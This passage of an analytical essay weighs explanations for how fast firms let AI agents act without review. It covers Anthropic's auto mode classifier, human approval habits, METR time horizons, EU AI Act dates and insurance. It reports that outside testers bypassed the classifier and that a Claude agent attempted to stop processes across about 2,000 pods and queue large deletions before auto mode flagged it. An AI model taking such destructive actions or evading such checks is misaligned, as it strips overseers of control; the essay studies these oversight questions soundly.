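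The comparison of flagged sessions is much weaker. It gives the share of flagged sessions that contained serious harm, but not how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly more harmful per session despite its lower percentage. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

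Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action when he works on production infrastructure. A mistake there is more likely to count as serious, however carefully he reviews the actions. If many users do the same, the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

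The 25% increase in pull requests has a similar problem. Enthusiastic developers may have adopted auto mode first, and they might have shipped more code anyway. The figure also counts proposed changes without measuring their quality.

Anthropic has the same commercial interest here as in its usage study, and it designed the comparisons and chose which ones to publish. But it acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Outside testers working with Anthropic found ways to bypass the tool, and Anthropic strengthened it in response.

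The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. That kind of limit doesn't depend on a person or machine recognizing a dangerous command.

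### Careful review, habitual approval or no review

Whether auto mode makes deployment safer depends on what it replaces. The table shows how many dangerous commands would get through out of every 100 an agent attempts. The figure for careful review is an assumption, and the others are based on the tester study.

| What the tool replaces | Get through before | Get through with the tool | Growth in dangerous attempts that would cancel the benefit |
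|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review that catches 95% | 5 | 11 | None, because harm has already risen |
| Habitual approval, as in the tester study | 86 | 11 | 7.8 times |
| No review | 100 | 11 | 9.1 times |

With a careful reviewer, the tool more than doubles the number of dangerous commands that get through, even if the agent does no extra work. With a reviewer who approves almost everything, the tool reduces that number, and the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to bring it back to its previous level. A 25% increase in output is far too small to do that, unless the extra work is also much more dangerous.

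The retailer's rollback tool also looks better if the clerks are poor reviewers. Earlier, halving h from 0.8 to 0.4 raised total harm from 0.075 to 0.35, because the retailer gave up checks that caught every error. If the clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, the same change would reduce total harm from 0.90 to 0.76. These totals include the errors that the clerks missed, but not any spread of those errors. The retailer would still leave many more refunds unchecked, but checking them would have caught few errors. With these numbers, halving h reduces total harm whenever clerks miss more than about 55% of errors.

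Nobody has measured how well careful reviewers do at this task, although Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even when fresh. The assumed accuracy of human review matters a great deal. In the medical-records study by Chatrath and colleagues, lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

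In most workplaces, some people review carefully and others don't. If the careful reviewers catch 95% of dangerous commands and the others review out of habit, like the testers, the tool lets more dangerous commands through only if careful reviewers were handling more than about 93% of them. That seems unlikely, given how often people clicked through the prompts.

But the careful reviewers may be the ones protecting the most valuable systems. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands. Ninety affect test systems, cost $100 each if they get through, and go to reviewers who approve out of habit. The other ten affect live systems, cost $100,000 each if they get through, and go to reviewers who catch 95% of them. About 78 commands get through, and the expected loss is $58,000. If auto mode replaces all the reviewers, only 11 get through, but the expected loss rises to $111,000. Using auto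 mode for the test systems and keeping the careful reviewers for the live ones would cut the expected loss to $51,000.

Some of Anthropic's customers do something like this. Kunsman manually checks production work. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, switches back to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code.

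Reviewers may also catch more problems when they have fewer actions to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the system refers more actions to them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, at high volume, requiring approval for every action catches less than auditing a sample of actions within well-defined limits. It recommends more autonomy when actions are reversible, when somebody has measured how well an independent check works, or when the volume would turn review into rubber-stamping. Coding in a test environment often meets these conditions, but sending a customer $20,000 usually doesn't.

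### New work that nobody would have left unattended

The comparison also has to include work that the tool made possible. At Gusto, though, auto mode probably made existing work safer. Prompts had been pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely, so some of the work done in auto mode would otherwise have had no review. About 10% of the company's sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action.

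At Nuro, by contrast, security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to skip permissions, but engineers hated approving every action. With auto mode, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and he found three pull requests in the morning. He told Vorwerck that only auto mode made this possible. A better control therefore led directly to more autonomy, as the missing-controls explanation predicts. But the agent also worked unattended for seven hours, and the risks of that count against the tool's benefits.

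The overnight work may well be worth the risk, since engineers still receive finished changes to review. But comparing the same command with and without auto mode would miss the risks of that work. Anthropic describes a long session on its own systems in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. But if the session ran that long only because of auto mode, the danger might not have arisen without it.

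Compensation can also take time to appear. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizations come to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Similarly, a firm that has used auto mode for six months without an accident may give its agents access to more systems. Anthropic's data on flagged sessions cover only May and June 2026, so they would not show any such change.

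Making auto mode the default may not reach the people who would benefit most. Anthropic didn't automatically switch users who had chosen their own default, though they might see a message suggesting auto mode. Someone who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks could carry on as before, while a careful reviewer who had never changed the settings would move to auto mode.

### The slower switch for enterprise customers

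Anthropic left auto mode optional for enterprise customers and for people using Claude through cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. On October 22, when it announced the default for most other Claude apps on individual and team plans, it said that enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version of Claude Code starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default on every plan. Administrators can still choose another default or turn auto mode off.

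The delay is weak evidence about what large firms want, because Anthropic set the schedule. But it shows that customers with access to the same models and tool can start with different levels of autonomy. An individual developer could accept the new default, while an enterprise administrator might need to consult security and legal staff first, a step that a more accurate model wouldn't remove.

The delay also makes it possible to measure risk compensation. Anthropic could compare teams that switched in August with similar enterprise teams that switched later, before and after each switch. It would need to count serious harm per developer across all sessions, including those its safety system didn't flag. If harm per command fell but harm per developer rose, the extra work would have more than offset the added safety.

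## What each explanation predicts for the pace of delegation

If unreliable models are the main obstacle, firms should give agents more autonomy soon after better models arrive. If missing controls are the obstacle, autonomy should rise when new tools, insurance and laws take effect. If the obstacle is the effort needed to check agents' work, autonomy should spread first where a program can do the checking.

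### When models become reliable enough

Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a firm wants an agent that completes eight-hour tasks 99% of the time. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent reaches 99% only on tasks about 1.45% as long as its 50% horizon, so the firm needs an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 ÷ 0.0145, or about 552 hours. The longest horizon among public models is 27 hours. Going from 27 to 552 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, or 16 months, so public models would reach 552 hours around March 2028 if the trend continues, and that horizon would be enough if the failure rate is constant.

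The same method gives dates for the retailer's decisions. A clerk's $2 check on a $50 refund is no longer worth its cost once the agent is right 96% of the time. For a manager's review of a $20,000 supplier dispute, the threshold is 99%. In the table, the first figure in each range is for a constant failure rate, and the second is for a rate that falls as tasks get longer (k = 0.6).

| Task | Success needed | 50% horizon needed | When public models reach it |
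|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute refund | 96% | 1.4 to 9.3 hours | Spring 2025 to early 2026 |
| One-hour supplier dispute | 99% | 69 to 1,160 hours | Spring 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Eight-hour task | 99% | 552 to 9,280 hours | March 2028 to May 2029 |

If errors were the only thing holding retailers back, they should already have stopped checking small refunds. In a small 2026 PYMNTS survey, 90% of retailers let agents only look up information, which suggests that most hadn't stopped. This counts against the unreliable-models explanation, unless agents' performance on METR's software tasks is a poor guide to how well they handle refunds.

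The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, and a trend 10% slower would add only about a month and a half to the 16 months. If the 27-hour figure is too high by a factor of 2.3, that adds about four months. METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

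A bigger question is whether the trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. METR's November estimate is still about tenfold a year. At the pre-2024 pace of about threefold a year, the 16 months would become 33.

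Forecasts of this trend have been reasonably good so far. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

### Has autonomy followed the time horizon?

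Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns grew at a rate that would double their length about every four months. That is close to METR's rate and somewhat supports the unreliable-models explanation. However, the growth didn't jump at model releases, and the data cover only a few months of one product.

If unreliable models were the main obstacle, delegation should rise as models improve. VentureBeat's surveys, though weak evidence, show a fall instead. The share of firms that let agents make unreviewed changes, or were building toward it, dropped from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about a fifth each month.

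Firms may also be seeing much less improvement than METR's figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Naam estimates that the METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts.

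Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He estimates the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a separate benchmark index, and some real workplace requests are impossible as written, which lowers the success rate at every task length. But any firm using agents faces vague and impossible requests. If most firms' experience resembles OpenAI's, the unreliable-models explanation predicts slow growth in autonomy even while METR's horizons double every few months. The retailer's dates in the table would then be much too early.

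### When tools, laws and insurance are ready

If missing controls limit autonomy, it should rise in steps. The clearest step so far came with auto mode, a new check rather than a new model. The two explanations still overlap, because auto mode relies on a model that can recognize dangerous commands, and an older model might have done this badly.

Written policies don't seem to produce the same effect. Forrester reports that more than half of enterprises have "agentic sprawl", meaning agents multiplying without coordination, even after adopting the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Forrester recommends starting agents on limited tasks with approval and rollback, then widening their autonomy as the controls prove reliable. At firms that follow this advice, autonomy would rise some months after they buy the tools.

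The most important legal dates for many firms are those for "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, and they apply to firms that use these systems as well as to firms that sell them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, a law now in force has postponed them:

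| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | – | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities | – | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Cooley says companies faced legal uncertainty because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. This is a missing control, since a firm can't pass an audit until there is a standard to audit against. The new law also requires the European Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that companies don't have to follow two sets.

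Most agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that the category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. The retailer's refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that decides which customers may pay in installments might be.

The delay makes it possible to test what is holding firms back. Suppose a European bank uses one agent to assess loan applicants' credit and another to detect fraud. Better models should help with both jobs, but the postponed duties apply only to the credit agent. If those duties were holding the bank back, it should have expanded the credit agent's autonomy faster than the fraud agent's after the postponement. If the missing standards were the problem, the bank should not yet have given the credit agent more autonomy.

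The dates could also make firms rush to deploy, because systems that go on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Firms may then avoid upgrading if they think a new model would count as a substantial modification. After that date, the human oversight duty could keep autonomy low in these uses however reliable models become.

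December 2027 is also three months before the date in the eight-hour example. If European firms give agents more or less autonomy around then, it will be hard to tell whether the law or better models caused the change. Agents outside the high-risk category, or outside the EU, would provide clearer evidence.

If liability is the obstacle, firms should extend their agents' autonomy soon after passing an audit of those agents or obtaining insurance for them. A better model wouldn't produce the same change unless insurers lowered their prices in response. Insurance terms usually change once a year, when firms renew most of their liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions would matter little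 when an agent issues a wrong refund. Cover for financial losses caused by an agent's errors is more relevant. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025 with insurance for agents and a standard for auditing them.

### When a program can check the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the first widely used AI systems mostly produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Nearly half of the agent tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, as the verification explanation predicts.

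But the other explanations also predict that programming leads in delegation. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Software teams can also usually undo mistakes. Programming is therefore where models are most reliable, controls are most complete and checking takes the least effort, so its lead doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

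OpenAI's own research work is a better test of the two explanations, because its agents' success varies so much by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

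Engineers can often test inference code by running it and comparing its speed and output with the old version's. If a test reliably identifies correct solutions, a 25% success rate may be good enough, because ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one that works. The real chance is probably lower, since agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. So if OpenAI's engineers let agents work alone on this code, easy verification matters more than reliability. If they supervise agents closely there but leave the training-run checks to them, reliability matters more.

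OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agent use has grown faster among the company's researchers than among its other teams. These groups have access to much the same models, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Researchers may simply be more interested in agents than other staff. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. A program can't easily check these decisions, but agents are also worse at work that requires judgment.

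Cost could slow delegation even where checking is easy. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. An AI developer may consider that worthwhile, but few retailers would.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delegation to spread more slowly than the time horizon suggests. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were very important but took a long time to change how organizations worked. Kapoor also worked on the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

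Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in consequential and safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organizations and regulation change slowly.

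This is closest to the explanations based on missing controls and ordinary obstacles, since a better model speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan adds in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A firm deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds would therefore learn little from METR's time horizons.

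Radiology offers some support. Prospect reports that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it has hired 55% more radiologists since then. AI has spread widely there without replacing the specialists. But the number of radiologists also depends on how many scans patients need, so these figures can't show how much the AI does without review.

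The comparison with electricity works less well for agents. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a software company can adjust how much autonomy its customers' agents have by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Use of agents has also spread quickly, nearly doubling in a year among respondents to Stack Overflow's survey.

However, those respondents work in technology, and most of them still rarely or never let an agent finish a task alone. Adoption can therefore be fast while delegation is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's predicted timeline of decades applies to consequential work, where delegation is slowest.

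Their prediction is hard to test after only 20 months. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they objected to readers who had come around to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, since they thought one product update was too little evidence. By the same reasoning, one impressive release wouldn't refute them. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated it as an open question whether AI is a normal technology. How firms handle consequential decisions would be better evidence. If many banks and hospitals let agents make such decisions without review within the next few years, the prediction that this will take decades would be wrong.

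### Gartner's cancellation forecast

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The first two reasons are ordinary obstacles, and the third is missing controls. In the same announcement, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma also blamed the models, saying they couldn't yet achieve complex business goals by themselves. A cancellation rate that high would therefore fit almost any explanation.

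It will also be hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because Gartner's announcement doesn't specify when a project must have started or whether one that never leaves the pilot stage counts as canceled. Many projects may be stuck in pilots. Forrester reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production. This fits Gartner's warning that projects would stall, but it doesn't show how many companies have canceled projects.

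Some cancellations will have little to do with agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents offered real ones, while many others had renamed chatbots or older automation software. A retailer's decision to cancel a renamed chatbot doesn't show whether it would trust an agent with refunds.

Many cancellations wouldn't necessarily mean less autonomy. A firm that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six more agents than before. Gartner itself predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. The reasons for the cancellations would be more informative than their number. If a retailer drops a refund agent because it pays the wrong customers, that supports the unreliable-models explanation. If the agent passes its tests but the retailer drops it because the payment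 system can't enforce a spending limit, the problem is missing controls.

### Work where the explanations disagree

The best evidence would come from jobs that lack only one of the three conditions. Agents have a high error rate when writing complex inference code, but engineers can test the code and discard bad versions. An agent that pays supplier invoices might rarely make mistakes, and a program can compare each invoice with the order, but the firm may be unable to recover a wrong payment. An agent that sorts customer complaints by cause might also be accurate, and the firm can easily re-sort them, but checking its work means reading the complaints again.

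| Work | If unreliable models are the limit | If missing controls are the limit | If costly verification is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex inference code | Late | Early | Early |
| Paying supplier invoices | Early | Late | Early |
| Sorting complaints | Early | Early | Late |

The table shows when firms would stop reviewing the agent's work under each explanation. A researcher could test these predictions by asking a few hundred firms when they dropped the approval step for each job, when they upgraded their models, and when they added new controls. The agents' error rates would have to come from the firms' own records, because an agent that sorts complaints well at one company may do it badly at another.
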